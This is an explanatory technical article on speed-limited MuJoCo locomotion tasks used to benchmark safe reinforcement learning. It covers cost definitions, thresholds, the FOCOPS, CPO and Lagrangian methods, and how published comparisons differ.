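# Speed-limited MuJoCo locomotion tasks as a test of safe reinforcement learning

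## What the tasks are and where they came from

Speed-limited locomotion tasks are simulations used to test safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to perform a task well while keeping some kind of harm within bounds. A simulated robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a separate cost when it moves too fast. The usual example is HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot whose reward at each time step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. An ordinary learning algorithm will teach it to sprint. In the speed-limited version, each time step spent above roughly 3.2 metres per second also adds 1 to the cost, and the algorithm has to keep the expected total cost of a run below a fixed limit.

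In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for picking actions is called the policy, which here is a neural network that takes in joint angles and velocities and outputs joint torques. An episode is one run, from a starting pose until the robot falls or 1,000 steps have passed, and the return is the total reward from that run. The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described in 2012. Running too fast does no damage in simulation, so the speed limit stands in for the damage that a real robot might do to itself or to people nearby.

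### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

The formal version of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. The constrained kind adds a cost function and a cost budget *b*. Write π for the policy, *s* and *a* for the state and action at step *t*, *r* for reward, *c* for cost and *T* for the number of steps in the episode. The task is then

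$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b.$$

A policy that meets the inequality is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) points out that linear programming finds that policy exactly if there are few states and the dynamics are known. A robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics meets neither condition, so people build learning algorithms for CMDPs and need tasks to test them on.

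The inequality is looser than the phrase "speed limit" suggests. It applies to the average over episodes, so a single run may go over budget without making the policy infeasible. It also applies to the total within each episode, so a robot could use its whole budget in one early burst and add nothing to the total for the rest of the run. Staying well under budget earns no reward, so a policy that uses a tenth of the budget ranks below one that uses all of it and runs slightly further.

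Papers differ in how they sum reward and cost over an episode. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), which made these tasks popular, uses a discount factor γ in both sums, so each later step counts less. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.99, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on all 1,000 steps has a discounted total cost of about 100 and an undiscounted total of 1,000. Readers therefore need to know which sum a budget refers to in order to interpret it.

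Zhang and colleagues keep cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty for speeding and using a standard algorithm, because they argue that the size of the penalty is very hard to get right. Too large a penalty can keep the agent from exploring, and too small a one lets it do dangerous things. Published scores illustrate the difficulty. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that HalfCheetah, trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores constraints, got a return of about 7,014 with some 933 steps over the limit. The best constrained policy returned about 3,337 with almost no speeding, so each speeding step added around 3.9 in reward. The same calculation for the four-legged Ant gives about 2.8. By these figures, a flat penalty of 3 per speeding step would outweigh the reward from speeding for Ant but not for HalfCheetah,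 and a designer could not have known either number before training the robots.

A budget avoids this because the designer states it in the units of the harm, in this case steps spent speeding. The algorithm, instead of the designer, then has to find the right trade-off between reward and cost. The Lagrangian method, for instance, subtracts cost times an adjustable multiplier from the reward and raises the multiplier for as long as the policy is over budget.

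### The six robots

The current standard versions of the tasks use six robots from Gymnasium, a widely used open-source collection of reinforcement learning environments. These versions keep Gymnasium's robot bodies and rewards and add a cost.

HalfCheetah has the simplest pay. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, it has nine body parts and eight joints, of which the policy drives six: the thighs, shins and feet, front and back. The policy sees 17 numbers describing the pose and its rate of change, though by default not how far the robot has travelled. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a full episode covers 50 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is

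$$r_t = \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.05} - 0.1\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2,$$

where *x* is the forward position and *a* the list of six torques, each between −1 and 1. Full effort on every joint costs 0.6 per step, little beside a running speed of several metres per second. The robot cannot end an episode early by falling, since Gymnasium sets no termination condition for it.

The other five tasks use different robot bodies, and most add a survival bonus, which is a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

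| Robot | Body | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane | Forward speed, less effort |
| Hopper | One leg with a torso, also in a vertical plane; three driven joints | Forward speed plus a survival bonus of 1, less effort |
| Walker2d | Two-legged walker in a vertical plane | Forward speed plus a survival bonus, less effort |
| Ant | Four-legged, free to move in any horizontal direction | Forward speed plus a survival bonus, less effort |
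| Humanoid | Human-like figure with arms and legs; 17 torques to set | 1.25 times forward speed plus a survival bonus of 5, less effort |
| Swimmer | Three-link snake in a fluid | Forward speed, less effort |

Because of the bonus, a robot can add to its return without going anywhere. Gymnasium lists a bonus of 1 per step for Hopper, so a Hopper that stays up for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects 1,000 from the bonus alone. TorchWM's *MuJoCo* page, which documents a separate software library, lists a bonus of 5 per step for Humanoid, which adds up to 5,000 for standing still for a full episode. Swimmer has no bonus, and Gymnasium gives it the same two-part reward as HalfCheetah.

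Ant's reward counts only movement along one axis, according to libnnc's copy of the Ant documentation, but the speed limit applies to its motion in the whole horizontal plane. When an Ant runs diagonally, the sideways part of its motion counts toward the limit but earns no reward.

### From one cheetah to six robots

Constrained tasks for simulated robots predate the speed-limited ones. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues tested their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), on tasks that restricted where the robot could go or what it could touch: running in a circle without leaving a safe strip, and gathering apples without touching bombs. In 2019 Chow and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook AI Research, reused both tasks and added one called HalfCheetah-Safe, which limited speed. The robot incurred a cost of 1 on each step where its speed exceeded 1, episodes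 lasted 200 steps, and the budget was 50. By a simple count of steps, the robot could exceed the limit for a quarter of the episode.

That paper was mainly about safety during training. The Lagrangian method may eventually reach a policy that meets the constraint, but it can pass through many that don't, which matters if a real robot is collecting the data. Chow and colleagues used Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving that a system stays stable, to turn the single budget for an episode into a condition that can be checked at each state. On HalfCheetah-Safe and the other tasks, their algorithms soon settled below the budget. The unconstrained algorithms exceeded it, and the Lagrangian versions hovered around it even after a grid search to tune the multiplier's starting value. This first known use of the speed limit had the same format as later ones, with several algorithms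 compared against one budget and two curves for each algorithm.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, reused the task under the name Safe-Cheetah, crediting Chow's team, and kept the speed of 1, the 200 steps and the budget of 50. Their algorithm estimates the cost the robot has probably incurred so far, adds the cost still to come, and corrects any action that would push the sum over budget. They report that it respected the limit through most of training, and more reliably than the Lyapunov approach. In their appendix, they also tried training each algorithm against a budget 20 per cent tighter than the real one, to leave a margin for error. This helped on Safe-Cheetah but not on their other two simulated robot tasks.

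"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space", published by Zhang and colleagues in the same year, introduced an algorithm called FOCOPS. It first finds the best feasible update, ignoring what the neural network can represent, and then moves the network towards that update. To test it, Zhang and colleagues put a speed limit on all six robots and compared FOCOPS with CPO and two Lagrangian algorithms.

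Zhang and colleagues changed the existing speed-limit test in a way that lasted. HalfCheetah-Safe's limit of 1 makes sense for that robot but has no obvious meaning for a swimming snake or a humanoid, so they set each robot's limit at half the level an unconstrained PPO agent reaches after a million samples. Their cost was the speed itself, added up over the episode, whereas Chow's team had counted the steps that exceeded the limit. The new rule can be applied to any robot that can learn to move, which lets a paper report results for several robots instead of one.

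### Safety-Gymnasium

In 2023 Ji and colleagues at Peking University packaged the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, which they published together with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Safety-Gymnasium is a rebuilt version of Safety Gym, a suite that OpenAI released in 2019 with three robots and three navigation tasks. Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, an interface to MuJoCo that its maintainers stopped supporting after 2021, and had become awkward to install. The new suite works with MuJoCo directly and has more robots and tasks.

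Safety-Gymnasium includes the speed-limit tasks under the name Safe Velocity. Its *Safe Velocity* page lists the same six robots as FOCOPS and sets each speed threshold at 50 per cent of the maximum velocity that a PPO agent reaches after a million training steps. This is so close to the 2020 FOCOPS rule that it seems very likely to derive from it, although Ji and colleagues discuss FOCOPS as an algorithm and not as the source of the tasks. The cost returns to the 2019 form used in HalfCheetah-Safe, which is 1 for a step above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

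Besides the velocity tasks, the suite has a larger group of navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects. In the Goal task, for example, the target moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it, so the policy has to respond to a changing scene. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, by contrast, the robot starts every episode in the same pose, apart from a little random noise, and runs over empty ground. A velocity task mostly tests whether an algorithm can hold a trained gait at the right speed. This makes it quick to run and easy to interpret, but much narrower than robotics, autonomous vehicles and industrial automation, the areas where Safety-Gymnasium says such tasks matter.

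The package also added eight multi-agent versions, in which several policies control one body. One HalfCheetah task has two agents controlling three joints each, and another has six agents controlling one joint each. Hopper has three agents with one joint each, and Humanoid has two, which control nine and eight of its 17 joints. The agents share a single reward, so they have to coordinate a gait and keep its speed down together. The evaluation by Ji and colleagues covered 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, the six single-robot velocity tasks and these eight, which were its only multi-agent tasks.

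By 2025 and 2026 researchers were using the velocity tasks in four lines of work. They first used the tasks with on-policy algorithms, such as FOCOPS, which learn only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy algorithms also reuse older stored data, as some of the methods that Chow and colleagues ran on HalfCheetah-Safe already did. Offline algorithms learn without access to the simulator from a fixed set of recorded runs, such as a log of HalfCheetah episodes, some within the speed limit and some over it. Safety filters check each action before the robot carries it out and replace it if it looks unsafe. The 2019 paper used a forerunner of these filters, a final network layer that swaps a proposed action for the nearest one that meets the constraint.

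## Setting the speed limit, the cost and the budget

Two different tests are called speed-limited HalfCheetah. In FOCOPS the cost is the robot's speed, while in Safety-Gymnasium it is the number of steps above a speed threshold. Both are CMDPs, but they favour different behaviour, and a budget set for one is meaningless in the other.

### Cost as speed

For a robot that moves along a line, Zhang and colleagues define the cost of a step as |*v*ₓ|, the absolute forward speed. For a robot that moves in a plane, they use the speed in any direction, √(*v*ₓ² + *v*ᵧ²). With *v* for speed and their discount factor of 0.99, the constraint reads

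$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}\,v_t\right]\le b.$$

The limit applies to the discounted total over a run, so no single step can break it. For HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues set *b* at 151.99. Since the discount weights of 1,000 steps add up to about 100, the budget allows a weighted average speed of about 1.52 metres per second. Early steps count far more towards this average than later ones. The first 69 steps, about three and a half seconds of a 50-second run, carry half of the weight. The first 230 carry 90 per cent, and the last 500 carry about 0.65 per cent. A HalfCheetah that ran at 1.5 metres per second for the first 500 steps and at 4.5 for the last 500 would average 3 metres per second over the run, yet its cost would be about 151.95, just inside the budget.

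An algorithm is unlikely to find that trick. The policy has no clock and picks torques only from the robot's current pose and motion. The training objective also discounts reward at the same rate, so going fast late in the run adds almost nothing to the objective. Still, the budget does little to limit how fast the robot is going by the end.

The published scores confirm that the paper discounts cost but not return. FOCOPS reached a return of about 1,612 on HalfCheetah, where reward is forward speed minus effort, so the robot must have averaged at least 1.61 metres per second. Its undiscounted cost would have exceeded 1,600, more than ten times the budget.

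One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' NeurIPS submission pointed out that speed enters both the reward and the cost, and asked what else the robot was optimising. On HalfCheetah there is little else. Discounted return there equals discounted forward speed minus effort, so it can never exceed the discounted cost, and the budget of 151.99 caps both. Once an algorithm has used up the budget, it can improve its objective only by using less effort or moving backward less. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid leave more to optimise, because their survival bonus also rewards keeping the robot upright.

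### Cost as a count of speeding steps

Ji and colleagues compute speed with the same two formulas as FOCOPS, but assign a cost of 1 when the speed exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Their appendix and the package's documentation give this definition, but the main text of their paper describes the cost as the speed itself, as in FOCOPS. Their results show that they used the 0-or-1 cost. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of about 933 on HalfCheetah while averaging at least 7 metres per second, and a sum of speeds would have exceeded 7,000. The 933 must also be an undiscounted count, since discounted costs of 0 or 1 could not add up to more than 100.

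The usual budget is 25, which lets the robot exceed the speed limit on 2.5 per cent of the steps in a full episode. For HalfCheetah, that is 1.25 seconds out of 50. Ji and colleagues use the same budget for their navigation tasks, where a unit of cost may stand for entering a hazardous area, so the number is not specific to speed.

Safety-Gymnasium's count of speeding steps and the FOCOPS sum of speeds can rank the same two gaits differently. At Safety-Gymnasium's current HalfCheetah threshold of 3.2096 metres per second, a robot that holds a steady 3.20 has a cost of 0, and one that holds 3.22 has a cost of 1,000, forty times the budget. Their FOCOPS costs would differ by less than 1%. A robot whose speed alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 from step to step averages only 3.0, so its FOCOPS cost is lower than that of the steady 3.20 robot, but Safety-Gymnasium counts 500 speeding steps. The count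 therefore favours a smooth gait just under the threshold, while the sum only requires a low average. The count also doesn't depend on how far a robot exceeds the threshold, so 25 steps at 10 metres per second add the same amount as 25 at 3.3.

The choice of cost also affects how an algorithm has to learn. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduced COX-Q, an off-policy algorithm designed to stay within the budget while it gathers data as well as after training, and compared it with several others, including CAL. Wu and colleagues had published CAL in 2024, after Safety-Gymnasium came out, but still used the robot's current speed as the cost in the velocity tasks. They updated CAL's networks 20 times for each step of new data. Li and colleagues used the 0-or-1 cost and cut this to one update per step, because they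 found that frequent updates on such sparse costs quickly make the policy too cautious to earn much reward. The two papers' CAL scores on these tasks therefore come from different costs and different training settings.

### The thresholds and their two versions

Safety-Gymnasium has released two sets of thresholds, v0 and the current v1. The table lists both alongside the FOCOPS budgets. The last column shows the average speed each budget allows in a full-length episode, which is the budget divided by 100, the sum of the discount weights.

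| Robot | v0 threshold (m/s) | v1 threshold (m/s) | FOCOPS budget | Average speed allowed by FOCOPS budget (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | 82.75 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | 81.89 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | 151.99 | 1.52 |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | 103.12 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | 20.14 | 0.20 |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | 24.52 | 0.25 |

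Between v0 and v1, the threshold rose by 2 per cent for Ant, roughly doubled for Hopper and grew almost fivefold for Swimmer, but fell by 40 per cent for Humanoid. On HalfCheetah, the increase allows up to about 330 more points of return, since one extra metre per second held for 1,000 steps adds 1,000 points. That difference is easily enough to change the rankings in a results table. The documentation gives no reason for the changes, and it labels the old thresholds with v1 task names, so anyone copying from the wrong table could run v0 limits under a v1 name.

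The last column has no fixed ratio to the thresholds either. The FOCOPS budget for Humanoid allows an average speed of about 0.2 metres per second, a seventh of the v1 threshold, while the budget for Hopper allows an average above the threshold.

For Swimmer, Safety-Gymnasium counts only velocity along the x-axis, because a limit on total speed would penalise the side-to-side bending that moves the snake forward. The general rule for robots that move in a plane, such as Ant and Humanoid, also counts sideways motion. Zhang and colleagues do not list which robots fall under which of their two formulas. They note that the untrained Swimmer policy was already over budget, which broke an assumption in FOCOPS's theory, although the algorithm brought the cost down after some training.

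### Half of what PPO reaches

Every number in the table comes from some form of the rule that a robot should go at half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. If the limit were too high for the robot to ever reach, the task would be ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it were very low, the robot could comply only by standing still. Half of PPO's speed should avoid both problems.

Zhang and colleagues halve PPO's discounted total, which gives most weight to the first few seconds, when the robot is still getting up to speed. Safety-Gymnasium halves PPO's maximum speed. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 1.52 and 3.2096 on HalfCheetah.

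The rest probably comes from the PPO agents. Zhang and colleagues report that FOCOPS kept about 42 per cent of PPO's HalfCheetah return, which puts their PPO agent at roughly 3,800 after a million samples. Ji and colleagues' PPO agent scored 7,014. Longer training, a better implementation or a different version of the robot could each explain the difference. Even within Safety-Gymnasium, the numbers are not quite consistent. A threshold of 3.2096 implies a maximum PPO speed of about 6.42, but an agent that scores 7,014 must average at least 7.01, which makes the limit less than half of that agent's speed.

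Half speed is also a much harsher limit for some robots than for others. FOCOPS earned only 42 per cent of PPO's return on HalfCheetah, but 87 per cent on Humanoid and slightly more than PPO on Hopper. The survival bonus explains much of this, since a slow Hopper collects the same bonus as a fast one.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked Zhang and colleagues how and why they had chosen 50 per cent, and whether FOCOPS would still beat the other algorithms at other levels. In the published appendix, they set the budget at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of PPO's cost on all six robots and trained FOCOPS at each level, using 10 random seeds. They report that it learned policies that met the constraint at all three levels. Because they ran only FOCOPS, the experiment shows that it can meet different budgets, but not whether it still outperforms CPO and the Lagrangian algorithms at 25 or 75 per cent. The appendix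 doesn't explain the choice of 50 per cent, which looks like a convention.

### Why two papers' numbers may not match

Version numbers in task names are confusing because some refer to the robot and others to the safety task. Zhang and colleagues' tasks have names such as HalfCheetah-v3, where "v3" is the version of the robot in OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. According to the instructions in their code release, *Implementation for First Order Constraint Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS)*, users select the ordinary Humanoid-v3 task and turn on the speed cost with a separate option. Safety-Gymnasium builds on the v4 robots but numbers its own tasks v0 and v1. The description "HalfCheetah-v3 with a velocity constraint" therefore identifies the robot's body and reward, but not its speed limit.

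Budgets vary as well, sometimes within one paper. Li and colleagues give an episode budget of 5 in their main text but 25 in their appendix, in both the task description and the table of settings. A policy that speeds on 20 steps per episode would stay within the budget of 25 but use four times the budget of 5. They cite 25 as the value recommended in the FOCOPS paper, but Zhang and colleagues did not use that figure for these tasks in that paper. Their six budgets range from 20.14 to 151.99 and limit discounted speed. The 25 probably came from Ji and colleagues' experiments, which use the same setting.

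An off-policy algorithm may also convert the budget before using it. The networks in COX-Q estimate discounted future cost, so Li and colleagues translate an episode budget *d* into

$$d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

where γ is the discount factor and *T* the episode length. This spreads the budget evenly over the episode and then applies the discount weights. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5 and a budget of 5 becomes 0.5. Someone who found 2.5 in a configuration file could easily take it for a limit ten times as strict as the real one.

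Li and colleagues also changed the simulator, running the velocity tasks in Brax, a physics engine that can simulate many robots at once on a graphics processor. They kept the thresholds from Safety-Gymnasium, which came from PPO agents in MuJoCo and may not amount to half speed in Brax. On Humanoid, none of the comparison algorithms learned to walk fast enough to reach the threshold, so their costs stayed near zero throughout. A table would show them all as compliant, though the limit never affected them. The same could happen in MuJoCo if an algorithm is trained for too few steps to learn to run, so the length of training matters too. The study used only four of the six robots, leaving out HalfCheetah and Swimmer because those two have differently structured rewards, so an average over its tasks is not comparable with an average over all six.

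Some tasks have little in common except the robot. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called RESPO on Safety HalfCheetah, a task from the Safety MuJoCo suite, which is separate from Safety-Gymnasium. They set the allowed cost at zero wherever a policy can avoid violations altogether. They object to positive budgets in general, arguing that a permitted average cost makes no sense for constraints such as avoiding collisions, and that choosing the amount takes a lot of tuning. However, a zero budget is much harder for some algorithms. In their tests, a Lagrangian version of PPO with a zero budget committed few violations but earned a return close to zero. RESPO scores on HalfCheetah therefore cannot be compared directly with Safe Velocity scores on HalfCheetah.

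### What a paper needs to state

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers asked Zhang and colleagues to print the budgets in the results tables, since readers could not otherwise tell which algorithms had complied. The published version does so. For the tasks as researchers now use them, a reader needs somewhat more:

- whether cost is speed or a count of speeding steps, and which directions of motion it includes for each robot;
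- the speed threshold for each robot, written out as a number, with the task version;
- the cost budget, and whether the reported costs and returns are discounted;
- the simulator, and the number of training steps;
- the return and cost of an unconstrained agent under the same conditions, so that readers can see whether the limit had any effect.

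## Running a comparison and what published ones found

Most comparisons on these tasks test a new algorithm against a few older ones, usually including a Lagrangian method, CPO and FOCOPS. These methods differ mainly in how they compute each policy update.

### How the methods update the policy

The Lagrangian method alternates between two steps. It gathers a batch of episodes and adjusts the network to raise expected return minus ν times expected cost, where ν is the multiplier. Then it compares the batch's average cost, *J*꜀, with the budget *b* and updates the multiplier:

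$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu+\eta\,(J_C-b)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Any standard algorithm can do the first step. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO).

This rule reacts late. In Safety-Gymnasium's HalfCheetah tests, each speeding step added about 3.9 in reward, so speeding is worthwhile until ν gets near 4. But ν keeps growing while the cost is over budget. By the time the robot has slowed enough, ν may be too high, and the robot becomes slower than it needs to be. Then ν shrinks, speeding becomes worthwhile again, and the cost climbs back over the budget.

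In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed damping this cycle with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that also runs thermostats and cruise controls. With *e* = *J*꜀ − *b* for the latest batch, the multiplier becomes

$$\nu=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e+K_I\sum e+K_D\,\Delta e\Big).$$

The middle term adds up past errors, as the ordinary rule does. The first term responds to the current error and the last to how fast the error is changing, so ν can start to fall before the cost reaches the budget. This rule has three settings to tune instead of one. Ji and colleagues warn that the multiplier will oscillate again if *K*ₚ is too large and respond slowly if it is too small.

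CPO builds the budget into each update instead of relying on a multiplier that adapts between batches. It needs the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*), which is how much more return an action should bring than the current policy's average in that state, and the same quantity for cost, *A*꜀. From the current policy πₖ, it looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le b,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

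The states come from πₖ and the actions from π. The first constraint uses data gathered by the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. This prediction is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so the second constraint limits their KL divergence, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ. The policies within that limit form the trust region. To solve the problem for a neural network, CPO replaces each expression with a simple approximation and works with a matrix that has a row for every network parameter. The approximations can put the new policy over budget, and CPO then needs further updates to bring the cost down.

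FOCOPS first solves the same problem over all possible policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if πₖ is within budget, the best nearby policy is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where *Z*(*s*) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Take λ = 1.5, the value they used, and ν = 1. Before rescaling, an action with an advantage of 1.5 and no extra cost becomes about 2.7 times as likely. If it also has a cost advantage of 1.5, its probability stays the same.

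The algorithm then fits the network to π* by ordinary gradient steps that reduce the KL divergence between them, skipping any state where the network has already moved too far from πₖ. This requires no large matrix. Zhang and colleagues fix λ and update ν by the Lagrangian rule, up to a cap, because solving the second optimisation problem that in theory gives both values is impractical for a robot. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian therefore optimise the same mixture of return and cost with the same kind of multiplier, and differ mainly in how they keep each update small.

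Zhang and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on how far the cost of π* can exceed the budget. The limit includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and it applies to π* rather than to the fitted network. How well FOCOPS keeps to a budget therefore has to be measured in experiments.

### From training runs to a ranking

In a fair comparison, researchers train every algorithm on the same task version, with the same budget and number of steps. They repeat the training with several random seeds, which change the starting weights and the noise. They then run each trained policy for some test episodes without further learning, and discard or mark the policies that exceed the budget before ranking the rest by return. Speeding earns reward, so an algorithm that ignores the limit will tend to top a ranking by return alone.

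Not every results table follows that order. Ji and colleagues print over-budget results in grey and the best compliant one in green. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) bolds the two highest returns and, separately, the two lowest costs. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), therefore has its HalfCheetah return of 3,322 in bold, although its cost of 195 is nearly eight times the budget.

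The standard deviations for that result, 3,430 for return and 389 for cost, are larger than the averages. With five seeds, these figures are consistent with four policies that comply and earn about 1,600 each, and one that speeds almost all the time and earns about 10,200. If so, none of the five policies is close to the average, and a count of compliant seeds would be more informative.

Average costs are noisy too, so an average slightly over budget may be due to chance. One reasonable rule is to mark an algorithm as over budget only if the whole confidence interval for its average cost lies above the limit.

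### The 2020 FOCOPS comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained four algorithms for a million samples with 10 seeds each. They averaged results over the last 100 training episodes instead of running separate tests, and computed 95 per cent intervals by resampling the 10 runs. The table gives returns, with discounted costs in brackets. "Over" marks costs that fail the interval rule.

| Robot (budget) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
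|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,586 (107.8, over) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,622 (164.9, over) | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper (82.75) | 1,434 (81.3) | 750 (87.6, over) | 1,167 (80.4) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 471 (18.9) | 4,062 (19.2) | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,530 (18.6) |
| Swimmer (24.52) | 29.7 (24.7) | 21.2 (28.6, over) | 20.3 (23.9) | 31.9 (25.3) |
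| Walker2d (81.89) | 2,074 (81.7) | 1,153 (80.8) | 1,040 (78.1) | 2,486 (81.3) |

FOCOPS had the highest return on five of the six robots. On the sixth, HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return but exceeded the cost budget by nearly 9 per cent, so FOCOPS ranks first there too if over-budget results are excluded. However, FOCOPS's own average cost was marginally over budget on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. With no allowance for noise, CPO would rank first on those two robots and FOCOPS on the other four.

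The most striking gap is on Humanoid, where FOCOPS earned 4,530 and PPO-Lagrangian 471. The survival bonus alone is 5 per step, so with a return of 471 the robot probably fell within the first 100 steps, a tenth of the episode. PPO-Lagrangian did far better in the paper's appendix, which tests different caps on the multiplier. There it earned 73 per cent of unconstrained PPO's Humanoid return at every finite cap, and 55 per cent with no cap. If FOCOPS's 87 per cent corresponds to 4,530, then 73 per cent is about 3,800, eight times the figure in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

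Hopper is affected too. In the appendix, PPO-Lagrangian with the paper's listed cap of 1 reaches 98 per cent of PPO's return on Hopper, against 101 per cent for FOCOPS. In the main table, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 1,434 and FOCOPS has 1,953. Averaged over the six robots, the appendix figures are 66 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and 73 per cent for FOCOPS. This modest lead for FOCOPS doesn't support the paper's statement that PPO-Lagrangian "deteriorates drastically" on the harder robots.

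Zhang and colleagues also took the policy from each algorithm's best compliant training seed and tested it on ten unseen seeds. FOCOPS had the highest return on every robot except Hopper, but it exceeded the cost limit on Humanoid (21.58 against 20.14) and HalfCheetah (158.39 against 151.99). Choosing the seed with the best training score tends to pick lucky runs, so some loss of compliance on new episodes is to be expected.

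### The 2023 SafePO comparison

Ji and colleagues ran eight constrained algorithms from their SafePO library on all six robots. They defined cost as the number of speeding steps and set a budget of 25. Besides the methods above, the eight included PPO with a PID multiplier, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) and Constrained Update Projection (CUP). PCPO and CUP first improve the policy and then move it back towards the budget.

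| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | Highest return within budget | Lowest return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,222 (5.4) | 3,291 (15.1) | 3,297, CUP | 2,276, PCPO |
| HalfCheetah | 3,025 (0.0) | 2,873 (2.9) | 3,337, PPO with PID | 1,744, PCPO |
| Hopper | 1,348 (22.3) | 1,539 (7.4) | 1,716, CUP | 1,348, PPO-Lagrangian |
| Humanoid | 6,587 (19.0) | 6,503 (23.2) | 6,621, PPO with PID | 5,864, PCPO |
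| Swimmer | 68 (27.7, over) | 56 (32.6, over) | 109, PPO with PID | 60, PCPO |
| Walker2d | 2,757 (4.9) | 3,116 (3.9) | 3,210, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1,698, PCPO |

"Over" here means that the average exceeds 25, since the paper gives no intervals. FOCOPS led on none of the six robots. On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than FOCOPS, whereas in the other study it earned a tenth as much. The different cost may account for some of the change in ranking, but it hardly explains why the Humanoid stays up in one study and apparently falls at once in the other.

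Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward between algorithms negligible, which is fair for Ant and Humanoid if PCPO is excluded, since the other seven algorithms are within about 8 per cent of each other. But on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the best compliant policy earned about 1.9 times as much reward as the worst. PPO with PID had the best result on three robots but came second to last on Walker2d, with a reward of 1,704.

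They also write that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, but four of the 48 results in their table exceed it. TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 59.85 on Humanoid, more than twice the limit, and 25.23 on HalfCheetah, barely over it. On Swimmer, FOCOPS had a cost of 32.62 and PPO-Lagrangian 27.68.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers mostly aim to stop algorithms from drifting back and forth across the budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a penalty that starts before the policy goes over. If *x* is the estimated amount by which cost exceeds the budget, their algorithm, IP3O, adds a multiple of this penalty to the quantity it minimises:

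$$\text{penalty}(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

Below the budget, the penalty is negative and so acts as a small bonus. The bonus levels off at α, which keeps the policy from becoming ever more cautious to increase it.

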